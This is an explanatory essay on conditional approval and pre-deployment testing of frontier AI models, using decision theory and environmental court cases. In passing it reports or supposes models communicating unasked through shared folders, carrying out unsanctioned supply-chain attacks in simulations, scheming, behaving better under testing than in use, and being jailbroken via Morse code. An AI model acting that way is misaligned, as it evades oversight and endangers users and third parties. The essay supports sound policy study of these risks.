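# Conditional approval and pre-deployment evaluation when risks are not yet understood

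## What a study condition is and when a risk counts as uncharacterised

Conditional approval is permission to go ahead on stated terms. Regulators of medicines, pesticides and nuclear plants have granted it for decades, and since 2023 governments and AI developers have adopted parts of the practice for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Some terms limit what the permit holder may do, while others require someone to investigate a question. Officials tend to order a study when they suspect a danger but cannot say how likely it is, how bad it would be or how it would come about. People disagree about whether such an order protects anyone.

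In an invented case, a company asks a national regulator for permission to release a model that carries out long tasks on its users' computers. In the company's own trials, copies of the model working for different customers began, without being told to, to leave one another short notes in shared folders. The notes were mostly about file formats, and no harm followed. The regulator's staff are still uneasy about two million copies doing this. One official worries about leaked business secrets, while another has no particular harm in mind, only a strong sense that something could go wrong.

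The regulator could refuse approval. That would protect the public from this model, but users would lose any benefit from it and no one would learn more about the risk. The regulator could approve the model without limits and hope it causes no harm. It could approve it with limits, such as ten thousand customers and no access to shared folders, though officials who don't understand the danger may pick the wrong limits. Or it could require a three-month study of five hundred copies running on a sealed network, with a record of what they write to each other and a report of the findings.

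### Conditions that inform and conditions that protect

A study condition requires somebody to gather information through a test, a trial or a monitoring programme. A protective condition itself limits harm, for example by capping the number of users, filtering the model's output or requiring the model to be shut down if something goes wrong. If nobody read any of the results, a cap would still limit the number of users, but three months of monitoring notes would protect no one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, similarly classes evaluations, audits and red-teaming (having people play the adversary and look for weaknesses) as risk analysis, and access controls and staged release as risk mitigation.

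One permit can contain both protective conditions and study conditions. The regulator might let the company sell to at most ten thousand customers with shared folders blocked, require it to log any other way the copies find of writing to each other, and promise to lift the cap once officials have accepted a report on the logs. The cap and the block are protective conditions, and the logging and the report are study conditions. The wording of the promise matters a good deal, because if the cap expires automatically after ninety days, the protection ends even if no one has learned anything about the risk.

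A study that must finish before release also protects people while it runs, because the product stays off the market. This protection comes from the delay, so a three-month delay with no study would protect the public just as much.

### Before release, after it, or in stages

*Debating the Precautionary Principle*, an essay from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), a US advocacy group, mentions several options short of a ban, including monitoring products already in use and imposing a moratorium while researchers do more work. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, makes the same point when he says precaution urges that "time and space be found to get things right", in a remark reproduced by the STEPS Centre, a research centre he co-directed. When the study takes place largely determines who is affected in the meantime.

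With a pre-approval study, the company must finish the work and the regulator must judge it before granting permission. The delay is a burden on the company and on the people the model would have helped. Public exposure is small but not zero, because the model already exists and the company's staff may be using it. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public.

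A post-approval study is one that the permit requires the company to carry out after the activity has begun. Researchers can observe real customers on real computers, which no sealed network reproduces. Meanwhile, users bear the risk, as do third parties who never chose the product, while the company collects the data and the revenue. If the result is bad, the regulator has to take away something that people have come to rely on. Bengio and colleagues note that repairs after deployment disrupt operations and that the measures currently available at that stage have limited effect.

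Staged release means release to successively larger groups, with each step depending on the results of the last. The earliest users bear risk on behalf of everyone who comes later, and how much can be learned from their experience depends partly on how many of them there are. If the notes in shared folders cause a serious loss for one customer in 50,000, a first stage of 1,000 customers has about a 2 per cent chance of producing at least one case, a stage of 10,000 about 18 per cent, and a stage of 100,000 about 86 per cent. These figures assume that cases occur independently and that somebody recognises them. A first stage with no reported cases is therefore decent evidence against common harms but not against rare ones. Limiting the number of customers also reduces risk less than it seems to when one malicious customer could injure a great many people who are not customers.

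### What nobody knows yet

Of the two uneasy officials in the invented case, one can name a harm but cannot say how likely it is, and the other cannot name the harm. Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) builds on the work of the economist Frank Knight, who used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure, and argues that expert advisers too often treat every other gap in knowledge as if it were risk in this sense. Stirling's *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) places these gaps on a grid, according to what people know about the possible outcomes and about how likely each one is.

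| | Clear and agreed picture of what could happen | No clear or agreed picture of what could happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Risk in this strict sense is the easy case, and it needs no special theory of precaution. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to transcribe dictated prescriptions, checks 20,000 transcripts and finds a wrong dose in 40 of them. If it also has records of what wrong doses have done to patients, it can multiply the error rate of 1 in 500 by the known range of injuries to estimate the harm, then compare that with the same estimate for human typists.

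Under uncertainty, an outcome can be named, but there is no sound basis for giving it a probability. Several AI companies were in this position in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and that the companies released them with additional safeguards. The harm was easy to describe, but a defensible probability was hard to give because it depends on the model, how many people want such a weapon and what other obstacles they face. Similarly, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment with some care, but decline to estimate a numerical probability of extinction.

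Ignorance is the state in which, in Stirling's words, "we don't know what we don't know". His examples are halogenated hydrocarbons, which seemed inert until scientists belatedly recognised that they were damaging the ozone layer, and spongiform encephalopathies, brain diseases that spread through animal breeding and the food chain by routes experts were slow to consider. A publication from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) adds that the possibility of a human form of "mad cow disease" was unexpected before people learned that the disease could pass to humans. Any AI example is slightly artificial, because once someone can describe a harm, they are no longer ignorant of it in this sense. The clearest example is the official with no particular harm in mind, but a more realistic one is the range of uses for a single general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues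 observe that the same few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that developers and regulators struggle to keep track of them all. Without a full list of uses, they cannot identify everything that might go wrong.

Ambiguity is disagreement about what counts as harm, and it can persist after the event. AI companies' published safety frameworks are a mild example, because they cover different risks and no experiment will show which set is right. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Nvidia's also covers persuasion and unlawful discrimination at scale.

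An uncharacterised risk is a possible harm whose mechanism, likelihood or size nobody knows well enough to estimate. The term covers both uncertainty, where the regulator can name the harm, and ignorance, where it can't. This difference affects how a study is designed. A regulator worried about leaked business secrets can commission a test for leaks, but one that can't name the harm can only commission a search for possible harms, which may not succeed.

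Not everyone accepts the distinction between risk and uncertainty. A Bayesian can always produce a probability, from judgement alone if necessary, and a regulator who approves or refuses a model acts as if some probability were true. Stirling grants that people can assign subjective probabilities but objects to presenting any one of them as the answer. His strongest evidence comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave no uncertainty range or a tiny one, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A Bayesian could still spread a probability across all 63 results, but the disagreement among them is a good reason to distrust a single confident figure in a field as young as AI safety.

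Stirling also warns that the grid does not rank knowledge as objectively better or worse, because how someone regards a body of knowledge is subjective. A developer may see a measured risk where an outside critic of the same model sees ignorance. The choice of category affects what gets studied, because a regulator that files the odd notes under "data leaks, probability unknown" will get a study of data leaks.

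A lack of knowledge does not automatically call for a study, either. *The Idea of Precaution*, an essay on regulating new biotechnologies, examines the thesis that people must prevent possible damage, or hold it to a permissible level, even if they know only that its probability is above zero. That duty would require protective conditions, not just a study. But almost every new product has some probability of causing damage, so the thesis needs a further rule about how much protection to demand.

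### What a pre-deployment evaluation consists of

For frontier models the usual study is a pre-deployment evaluation: testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when evaluators try to draw out its abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own tests, and its 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main methods. Automated question sets, with another model grading the answers, cover many topics cheaply. In agent tasks, evaluators give the model software tools and a goal, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts also probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies measure how much the model helps people do a task, compared with existing tools such as internet search.

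A model's ability to do something is different from its tendency to do it. Any model that can write a file can leave a note in a shared folder, but the regulator in the invented case was unsettled because this one did so unasked. Evaluators test such tendencies by putting a model in a realistic situation and watching what it does. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, that OpenAI's model carried out these attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than the company's earlier models did. Such counts resemble risk in Stirling's strict sense, but they are frequencies in a simulation, and the odds in ordinary use remain uncertain.

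In safeguard tests, testers attack the model's protections as a malicious user would. These protections are its training to refuse harmful requests, its filters and its monitoring. By late 2025, two years of government-led testing had covered cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

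In its 2024 account, the AI Security Institute set out three tiers of testing effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of more tailored work, including attempts to draw out hidden abilities and some expert red-teaming. A large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards. It did not say how often a lighter tier would miss something a more intensive one would have caught, which matters because testing may stop after a clean result in the lighter tier.

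### Who runs the tests, and with what access

Developers test their own models and know them best, but they also want to sell them. Outside evaluators, including government institutes and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, can check a company's claims without that conflict of interest. Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders may notice things insiders miss, but that limited access hampers them.

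In the United States, the government tests AI models through CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major US developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). Because developers take part voluntarily and no official's permission depends on the results, these tests are study conditions only in a loose sense.

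The centre is also small. By November 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

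Evaluators need more access to a model than customers get. The AI Security Institute asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks). If a tester gets only refusals, they can't learn what an attacker would obtain by getting past them. NIST says developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have safeguards reduced or removed.

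The British institute also wants regular talks with the developer's technical staff, the developer's own results for comparison, and enough time before release to report back. Some of its requests are meant to keep information from the developer, such as a guarantee that the company will not log the test questions. To save time, the institute writes its experiments and draft reports before it receives the model. Even with these arrangements, it thought the science was not mature enough for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

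Suppose the regulator in the invented case orders its study and the evaluators get everything they ask for. Five hundred copies write to each other on a sealed network for three months, and an official receives a report. Customers are safer after release only if the evaluators found a real harm and someone with the power to change or stop the release did so in time. Does requiring the study reduce the chance of harm, or its size, and through what steps?

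## The case that a required evaluation is a safeguard

The argument that a required study protects people starts from the idea that information is worth having when it can change a decision. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set this out in "Information Value Theory" (1966), with an example that the blog article *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells. A construction company is bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest sealed bid, and it wants to know how much to pay a spy who can reveal the lowest rival bid.

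Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work would cost the company 100 and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 110 or 130. Without the spy, the company's best bid is 129, which wins half the time and earns 14.5 on average. (A bid of 109 would always win but earn only 9.) With the spy, it can bid 109 against 110 and 129 against 130, earning 19 on average. The spy is therefore worth up to 4.5, but nothing if the company has already submitted a bid it cannot change.

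A regulator who orders a three-month study of five hundred copies of an AI model is in much the same position. The study is worth paying for only if some findings would lead the regulator to release the model and others would lead the regulator to stop or change it.

### Why wait for the answer

Howard's argument is a reason to learn, but it doesn't by itself justify delaying a release in the meantime. Economists supplied a reason to delay in 1974, while considering natural areas that development would permanently destroy. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry that same year developed what economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. It arises only where there is uncertainty, an irreversible action, and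 a chance to learn more.

A hypothetical dam would bring benefits of 120 but flood a valley. The valley is worth either 20 or 180 to future generations, with equal probability, and a survey next year will show which. Its average value is 100, so a planner who has to decide today builds the dam. A planner who can wait will build only if the valley turns out to be worth 20. Even if a year's delay reduces the dam's benefits to 110, waiting yields either 110 from the dam or a valley worth 180. That averages 145, which is 25 more than building now. If engineers could drain and restore the valley at no cost, the planner should build now and restore the valley if the survey showed it was worth 180.

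The release of an AI model falls between these cases. A company can switch off a model running on its own computers, but it can't recall the weights (the numbers that make up the model) once they are published or stolen. It also can't reverse an injury a user has suffered. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for a model with published weights than for one the company hosts, and strongest where the harm itself is permanent.

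The source of new knowledge also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, a regulator may learn very little from a three-month delay unless somebody runs tests during it. This favours a study over a moratorium alone. But some information comes only from use, so waiting does not produce it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities whose effects on other people become clearer only after the activity has begun, when undoing it is costly.

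*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some of the standard conclusions about option value need changing when a developer can choose how much to build, rather than only whether to build. Staged release gives a regulator the same kind of choice, so the value of waiting before any release may be smaller than the dam example suggests.

### How much harm a study avoids

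A study prevents harm only if the harm is there, the evaluators find it, someone changes or stops the release as a result, and that response prevents at least part of the damage. Multiplying the probabilities by the size of the harm gives the expected harm avoided, compared with releasing the model without a study:

**Expected harm avoided = p × s × a × r × H**

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
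|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the harm is present | 0.1 |
| s | Detection probability: the chance that the study reveals a harm that is really there | 0.6 |
| a | Response probability: the chance that an adverse result changes or stops the release | 0.5 |
| r | Share of the harm that the response avoids | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the harm if nobody prevents it | 1,000 |

These values are invented to show the arithmetic, and H could stand for injuries, money or any other loss. Without a study, the expected harm is p × H, or 100. With a study, the probability that evaluators detect the harm and someone responds is s × a, and the response then prevents a share r of the harm. The expected harm is therefore p × H × (1 − s × a × r), or 73, which is 27 less than without the study.

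Of the remaining 73 units of harm, 40 come from harms that evaluators miss, 30 from harms that they find but nobody acts on, and 3 from damage that occurs despite a response. With these figures, raising the probability of a response by ten percentage points would avoid another 5.4 units, while raising the probability of detection by the same amount would avoid another 4.5. A government that spends its whole budget on better tests may therefore be neglecting the weaker step, which is acting on the results.

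If a is zero, the study avoids nothing, however good the tests are. Sienicki and Sienicki describe three ways for an evaluation to fail: a capability can go undetected, people can misunderstand its significance, or they can let other priorities override an accurate result. The first lowers s, and the other two lower a, which outsiders often can't observe. For instance, Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about whether its models were capable of scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the external reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research.

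The timing of the study mostly affects r. If the regulator allows the release first and receives the results a year later, much of the damage may already have happened. With r at 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the study avoids 9 units of harm instead of 27. Real use might reveal more than a laboratory, which would raise s. But to get back to 27, the combined chance of finding the harm and acting on it would have to rise from 30 to 90 per cent.

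### Compared with what?

The figure of 27 assumes that the alternative is release without testing. Most large developers already run their own tests, so a legal requirement adds only the harm avoided beyond what those tests would achieve. Suppose the company's voluntary testing had a 50 per cent chance of finding the harm and its managers had a 30 per cent chance of acting on the finding. That testing would avoid 13.5 units without any regulator, and the requirement would avoid another 13.5. Requiring companies to give outside evaluators access may be one way to improve on voluntary testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that external evaluators can interpret their own findings better, and check a company's safety claims, if they see its internal tests and results.

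If a regulator would otherwise have refused permission, approving the model after the study raises the expected harm of release from zero to 73, in return for whatever good the model does. So a study condition can be a safeguard when it replaces unconditional approval and an added risk when it replaces a refusal. People who disagree about whether a particular condition made anyone safer may simply be making different assumptions about what the regulator would have done without it.

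Evaluations also have drawbacks, which must be weighed against the harm they prevent. Some come from the testing itself. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that developers may create dangerous versions of models to improve their safety methods, and that thieves could steal these versions or staff could release them by accident. Delay keeps users from the model's benefits for a few months, although it also postpones any harm. Evaluators also sometimes flag a harmless model as dangerous.

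Suppose testing causes an expected 1 unit of harm and delay causes 5, after allowing for the harm it postpones. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate, the chance that the study flags a harmless model, is 10 per cent. Nine models in ten are harmless in this example, so the chance of a false alarm is 9 per cent. Officials can't tell true alarms from false ones and act on half of each. If wrongly holding back a harmless model causes 200 units of harm, false alarms cause 9 on average. This brings the total harm to 15 and reduces the net gain from 27 to 12. If officials never act on alarms, false ones cause no harm, but testing and delay still cause 6 units, so the public is worse off than with no study.

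### What a clean result is worth

On the same figures, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10 per cent to about 4.7 per cent. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are harmful, and the study flags 60 of them and clears 40. The other 900 are harmless, and the study flags 90 of them and clears 810. It therefore clears 850 models, of which 40 are harmful.

A regulator can easily undo that improvement. If officials lift a cap on customers because of a clean result, and this doubles the damage a harmful model would do, the expected harm from a cleared model rises from 47 to 94, nearly what it was before testing. A second clean study would lower the chance of harm to about 2 per cent if its errors were independent of the first study's. Evaluators who use similar methods tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would probably be higher.

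An adverse result is also less conclusive than it sounds. Only 60 of the 150 models the study flags are harmful, so a flagged model has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. An official who insists on better-than-even odds would never act on a flag, and the study would prevent no harm. In this example that would be a mistake, because a 40 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 400, twice the loss from wrongly holding back a harmless model. A regulator would do well to decide, before ordering the study, how strong the evidence must be to justify holding a model back.

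### Why a developer might build a safer model

So far the calculation has treated p, the chance that the model is harmful, as fixed before the study begins. But a developer who knows that a bad result will block release has a reason to find and repair faults first. If this reduced p from 0.1 to 0.08, the expected harm would fall by 20 before any official saw a result. With the harm that the study itself avoids, the total reduction would be about 42, compared with 27 without the repairs.

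The best-developed version of this argument comes from drug regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines "approval regulation", the system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new drugs. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the data to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the testing requirement and the veto strengthen each other. Because the agency will not approve a drug without particular test results, it can set rules for how companies produce them, and it has a reason to check that companies followed those rules.

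Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator probably demands stronger evidence than they would demand of themselves. Drug companies also have a longer-term motive. Their newest products tend to be the most profitable, partly because of patents, so even a successful company needs to keep winning approvals. A good reputation with the agency can make approval more likely and faster. An AI developer that releases several models a year would presumably feel similar pressure if an agency had to approve each one. CAISI cannot block a release, so its voluntary evaluations do not create this pressure.

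*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a contrasting case, in which the regulator can't investigate until the product is on the market. The company can spend part of its resources investigating possible harms, but this lowers its chance of developing the product at all. After release, the regulator can fine the company if someone has established the harm, or try to ban the product without proof. Figueroa and colleagues find that rules which lead the regulator to act efficiently at that point leave the company with no incentive to investigate early.

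When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so discovering the harm would only get the company fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans any product whose harm nobody has measured. A company could avoid the ban by measuring the harm, but the fine would then take all of its profit. The rules could restore the incentive to investigate by threatening a ban when the expected harm is modest or limiting fines when it is large, but either change would make the regulator's later decisions less efficient. Figueroa and colleagues do not compare these rules with a compulsory study before release. Still, their result gives a reason to want one, because a company that gains nothing from looking for harm may not look unless it is required to.

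A developer who must pass a test will invest in passing it, but there are easier ways to do that than building a safer model. The developer might train the model on problems like the evaluators' or teach it to behave well in situations that resemble a test. Carpenter and Ezell worry that training may lead advanced models to behave better during testing than in actual use. If such training halved the detection probability to 0.3 without changing the danger, the study would avoid 13.5 units of harm rather than 27, and clean results would be less trustworthy. The incentive argument is therefore strongest when the developer can't predict the tests in detail and the easiest way to pass is to remove the fault.

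### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

A regulator can do more than rely on one study before release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Emeric Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares three tools: approval before release, compulsory withdrawal after it, and liability, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes. In the paper's model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Tests before release cost money and gradually shift everyone's belief about whether the product is good. Once it is on sale, learning continues at no direct cost, but a bad product does damage in the meantime.

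An ideal planner would abandon the product if confidence in it fell low enough, release it if confidence rose high enough, and withdraw it later if enough bad news came in. Henry and colleagues show that an unregulated company would release the product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

The tools needed to correct this depend on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all the benefit, making it pay for the full damage is enough, because its interests then match society's. If others share the benefit, full liability makes the company give up on promising products too early. The company is more willing to keep testing if a regulator can order the product withdrawn instead, because it keeps what it earned before the order.

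For products with small benefits to others, the best policy combines approval standards, withdrawal standards and liability. The regulator sets both standards where the ideal planner would, and liability discourages the company from testing a poor product for too long in the hope of getting it approved. For products with large benefits to others, the best policy drops liability and makes both standards more lenient, because a company that expects too little reward will not pay for the tests. A demanding study condition can therefore lead to less testing, since the regulator controls the standard for approval but the company decides when to give up.

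The model supports combining study before release with a working power to withdraw, rather than relying on either alone. But its assumptions favor learning after release. It assumes that withdrawal costs nothing and ends the damage, which is not true of an AI model whose weights are public. It also assumes that liability works because the company actually pays, whereas Figueroa and colleagues note that legal limits on damages often keep fines from becoming very large even when the harm is serious. Where neither withdrawal nor liability is effective, more of the protection has to come from approval. The model also assumes that everyone knows how informative the tests are, but nobody knows this for frontier AI.

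### Whether AI fits the pattern

Carpenter and Ezell do not recommend simply copying the FDA. A drug is an identifiable molecule, so results from thousands of patients who took it can be pooled. Other companies can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs a new study. There is also little danger that anyone will steal and use a rejected drug, but a rejected AI model is still worth stealing, so refusing permission may prevent less harm than the 90 per cent in the worked example.

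Supervision is harder as well. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and they find no comparable oversight of AI developers. A developer might also move its work to a country with weaker rules, although a large project could be visible because training requires so much computing power.

Their deepest doubt is about measurement. Drug regulators know from long experience that a new medicine may damage the liver, how to detect the damage and what it tends to lead to. Catastrophic risk from AI has no such well-established indicators. They add that red-teaming resembles the stress tests that regulators apply to banks, because both tend to cover dangers that somebody has already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

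Carpenter and Ezell see these as obstacles that regulators might overcome by learning, and the FDA's history partly supports this view. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but did not let it block new ones. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Regulators might likewise learn from early reporting rules for AI which tests are worth requiring. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms could occur before regulators have learned enough, and could be hard to recover from.

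### When nobody can say what to look for

The main objection to the calculation is that no one can estimate s for a harm that no one has described, because evaluators can't count how often they would catch something if they don't know what it is. The detection probability of 0.6 made the worked example look precise, but a regulator with only a vague sense of danger would have to guess it. Even for harms that people can name, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release.

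One reply is that the regulator does not need an exact value for s. With the other values as before, the benefits of the study exceed its costs if s is above one third, and an official who cannot choose between 0.5 and 0.7 may still be confident that it is. This reply works well under uncertainty, provided evaluators have some experience of looking for the harm, but poorly under ignorance, because the one-third threshold also depends on how likely and how large the harm is.

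The regulator also cannot assume that any test is better than none. Suppose the study has a 10 per cent chance of flagging a model, whether or not the model is harmful. If the probability of harm was 10 per cent before the study, it is still 10 per cent after a clean result, so officials have learned nothing, though they may feel safer.

The better reply is that a study may narrow what is unknown, even if it can't establish that a model is safe. In the invented case, the evaluators might watch five hundred copies for three months and find that they pass notes only through shared folders. Officials still would not know what harm the notes could do, but they would have a reason to block shared folders rather than guess at a cap on customers. The study would then have changed a decision, as Howard's argument requires. How much this improves safety depends on whether officials have the power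 to impose the block and whether two million copies would find a route that five hundred did not.

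## The case that a study condition postpones mitigation

In the worked example, a study that nobody acted on prevented no harm. Judges in several environmental cases have made a similar point. A study produces knowledge, but only a later act, such as refusing a permit or capping the number of ships, reduces harm. Officials who have already approved a project are under less pressure to take that step. If this is right, attaching a study to an approval delays protective action and may make it less likely. Each case depended on the wording of a particular statute, so the reasoning applies to other fields better than the rules do.

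### A sewage plant in Gualala

The California Court of Appeal's *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988) concerned Harold Miller, who wanted to build a 40-unit motel and a 120-seat restaurant in the small coastal town of Gualala. The town had no sewer system, so he planned a private treatment plant that would spray treated water over a hillside. Robert Sundstrom owned a shopping mall 200 feet downhill.

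Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a local government must prepare an environmental impact report on any project that may significantly affect the environment. If it finds that a project would not, it can issue a "negative declaration" instead. County staff answered "no" to 38 of the 43 questions on a checklist and recommended a negative declaration. When people at the hearings raised concerns about runoff, the staff added conditions to the draft permit. One required Miller to submit an engineer's study concluding that the plant would not harm ground water or the neighbours' sewage systems. Another required Miller to submit a study of erosion and flooding and adopt any remedies the engineer recommended.

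On paper, the second condition guaranteed a response to a bad result, but the court rejected both conditions. State rules required an applicant to build any remedies into the plans before the public reviewed the negative declaration. The court wrote that a study done after approval would "inevitably have a diminished influence on decisionmaking" and would resemble an after-the-fact justification. The county had also handed its own duty to assess the project to the applicant, and neither study would go through the public review that a full report receives.

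The court's remark about diminished influence is a claim about how officials behave, but the court cited earlier decisions to support it, not evidence of what happens to late studies. The facts of the case give it some support. Before the final vote, Miller hired a civil engineer, George Rau, who found no problem because he calculated that the sprinklers would apply only 73 per cent of the water that plants and evaporation could remove. But Rau assumed 0.16 inches of spray a day, while the firm designing the plant had said about 0.33. At the firm's rate, the sprinklers would apply roughly 150 per cent of the water that Rau estimated could be removed.

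The county supervisors approved the permit four to one. But Rau's study was already in the record, so Sundstrom could use it in court, and some of his best arguments came from it. A later study with the same flaw would have gone only to the planning commission and county staff.

### Cruise ships in Glacier Bay

In 1996 the US National Park Service raised the summer limit on cruise ships entering Glacier Bay, Alaska, from 107 to 139, with a possible further rise to 184. In its environmental assessment, the service predicted more noise and disturbance for whales, porpoises and seals, and a higher risk of collisions and oil spills, but repeatedly described the extent of these effects as "unknown". It nevertheless issued a finding of no significant impact, which under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) allowed it to skip a full environmental impact statement, and promised a programme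 of research and monitoring. A conservation group sued. The trial judge thought a modest increase could go ahead while researchers did the studies.

A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed, writing in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Bruce Babbitt* (2001) that the service had "the process exactly backwards". The judges used the promised studies as evidence against the service. By proposing to study how ships affected wildlife, they reasoned, it had conceded that the effects could be determined. Cruise ships had been entering the bay for years, so researchers could study the existing traffic and project the effects of an increase. The service also planned to test its protective measures, such as a 10-knot speed limit, which showed that it did not yet know whether they would work.

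This argument is weaker when a new activity's effects can be studied only after it begins. The court seems to have left room for such a case, since it faulted the service for not explaining convincingly why it couldn't get the information beforehand.

The court ordered traffic back to its pre-1996 level but left the new whale-protection zones and oil-spill plans in force. MarineLink, a shipping news site, reported in August 2001 that the trial judge's resulting order would affect thousands of tourists who had already booked. Holland America Line, which had joined the case, argued that its losses outweighed the possible damage to the bay. The judges rejected this argument, partly because the company had known of the objections for about five years. Still, if the study had been finished before traffic increased, those passengers would have avoided the disruption.

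Protective conditions can also weaken once an agency has approved a project. According to the National Park Service's *Glacier Bay Vessel Management*, a federal law stopped the service from imposing the plan's conditions on air, water and oil pollution where they went beyond what other agencies already enforced. The law also ruled out noise limits unless scientific information supported the need for them. A lack of knowledge about noise had not stopped the service from letting in more ships, but it could now keep the service from limiting their noise.

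### A seabed mine off Taranaki

The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Trans-Tasman Resources Limited v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021) is a harder case because the monitoring was to take place before any mining. The company wanted to extract iron sand from 66 square kilometres of seabed, at up to 50 million tonnes a year for 35 years. It would return about 90 per cent of the material to the sea floor, creating a plume of sediment. A four-member committee of the country's Environmental Protection Authority split evenly, and the chair used a casting vote to decide in the company's favour.

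The committee accepted that it knew little about the area's seabirds and marine mammals. Nobody had systematically surveyed the birds at sea, and the evidence on whales and dolphins was incomplete. Its conditions required two years of monitoring before mining began, followed by management plans that drew on the results. Mining was to have "no adverse effects at a population level" on listed species, but the company would define the warning signs of such an effect on seabirds later, in one of the plans. The authority would have to certify the overall monitoring plan, but if it gave no decision within 30 working days, the plan would be certified automatically.

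All five judges agreed that the committee had breached its statutory duty to favour caution and environmental protection when information is uncertain. The committee knew too little about these species to be satisfied that the conditions would avoid, reduce or repair the harm. Justice Ellen France, writing for herself and Justice William Young, observed that nobody could tell whether the death of one Hector's dolphin or of ten would count as a population-level effect.

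The court did not hold that monitoring before work begins is unlawful. France and Young thought the statute allowed the monitoring conditions, while Justice Susan Glazebrook considered the opposite "strongly arguable" but left the point undecided. Under the court's decision, consent can also be lawful despite incomplete information if the authority, taking a cautious approach, is satisfied that conditions will deal with the harm.

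The judges split three to two on public participation. Chief Justice Helen Winkelmann, Glazebrook and Justice Joe Williams held that the arrangement denied the public a say on a fundamental part of the application. Williams said that a management plan normally shows how a company will stay within set limits, but the first purpose of these plans was to set those limits. France and Young disagreed because the company had filed drafts of the plans with its application.

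Mining would not have harmed any dolphins during the two years of monitoring. But afterwards the company would already hold a 35-year consent, and the authority would only have to certify plans, not decide again whether to allow mining. An authority that knows too little must refuse approval, so missing information counts against the applicant at that stage, whereas after approval officials need a reason to intervene. A majority sent the application back for reconsideration, while Glazebrook would have ended the application without sending it back.

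### When the details can wait

Still, an agency does not have to settle every detail first. *Sundstrom* itself upheld some conditions that depended on later approvals. Miller's plant had to meet air and water quality standards, and the county had enough information to expect that it would. The permit also required state and county agencies to approve a plan for disposing of the plant's sludge, and the California Court of Appeal called that condition proper on its face. But Miller had no such plan and no county-run disposal site could take the sludge, so the county was trusting that somebody would find a solution.

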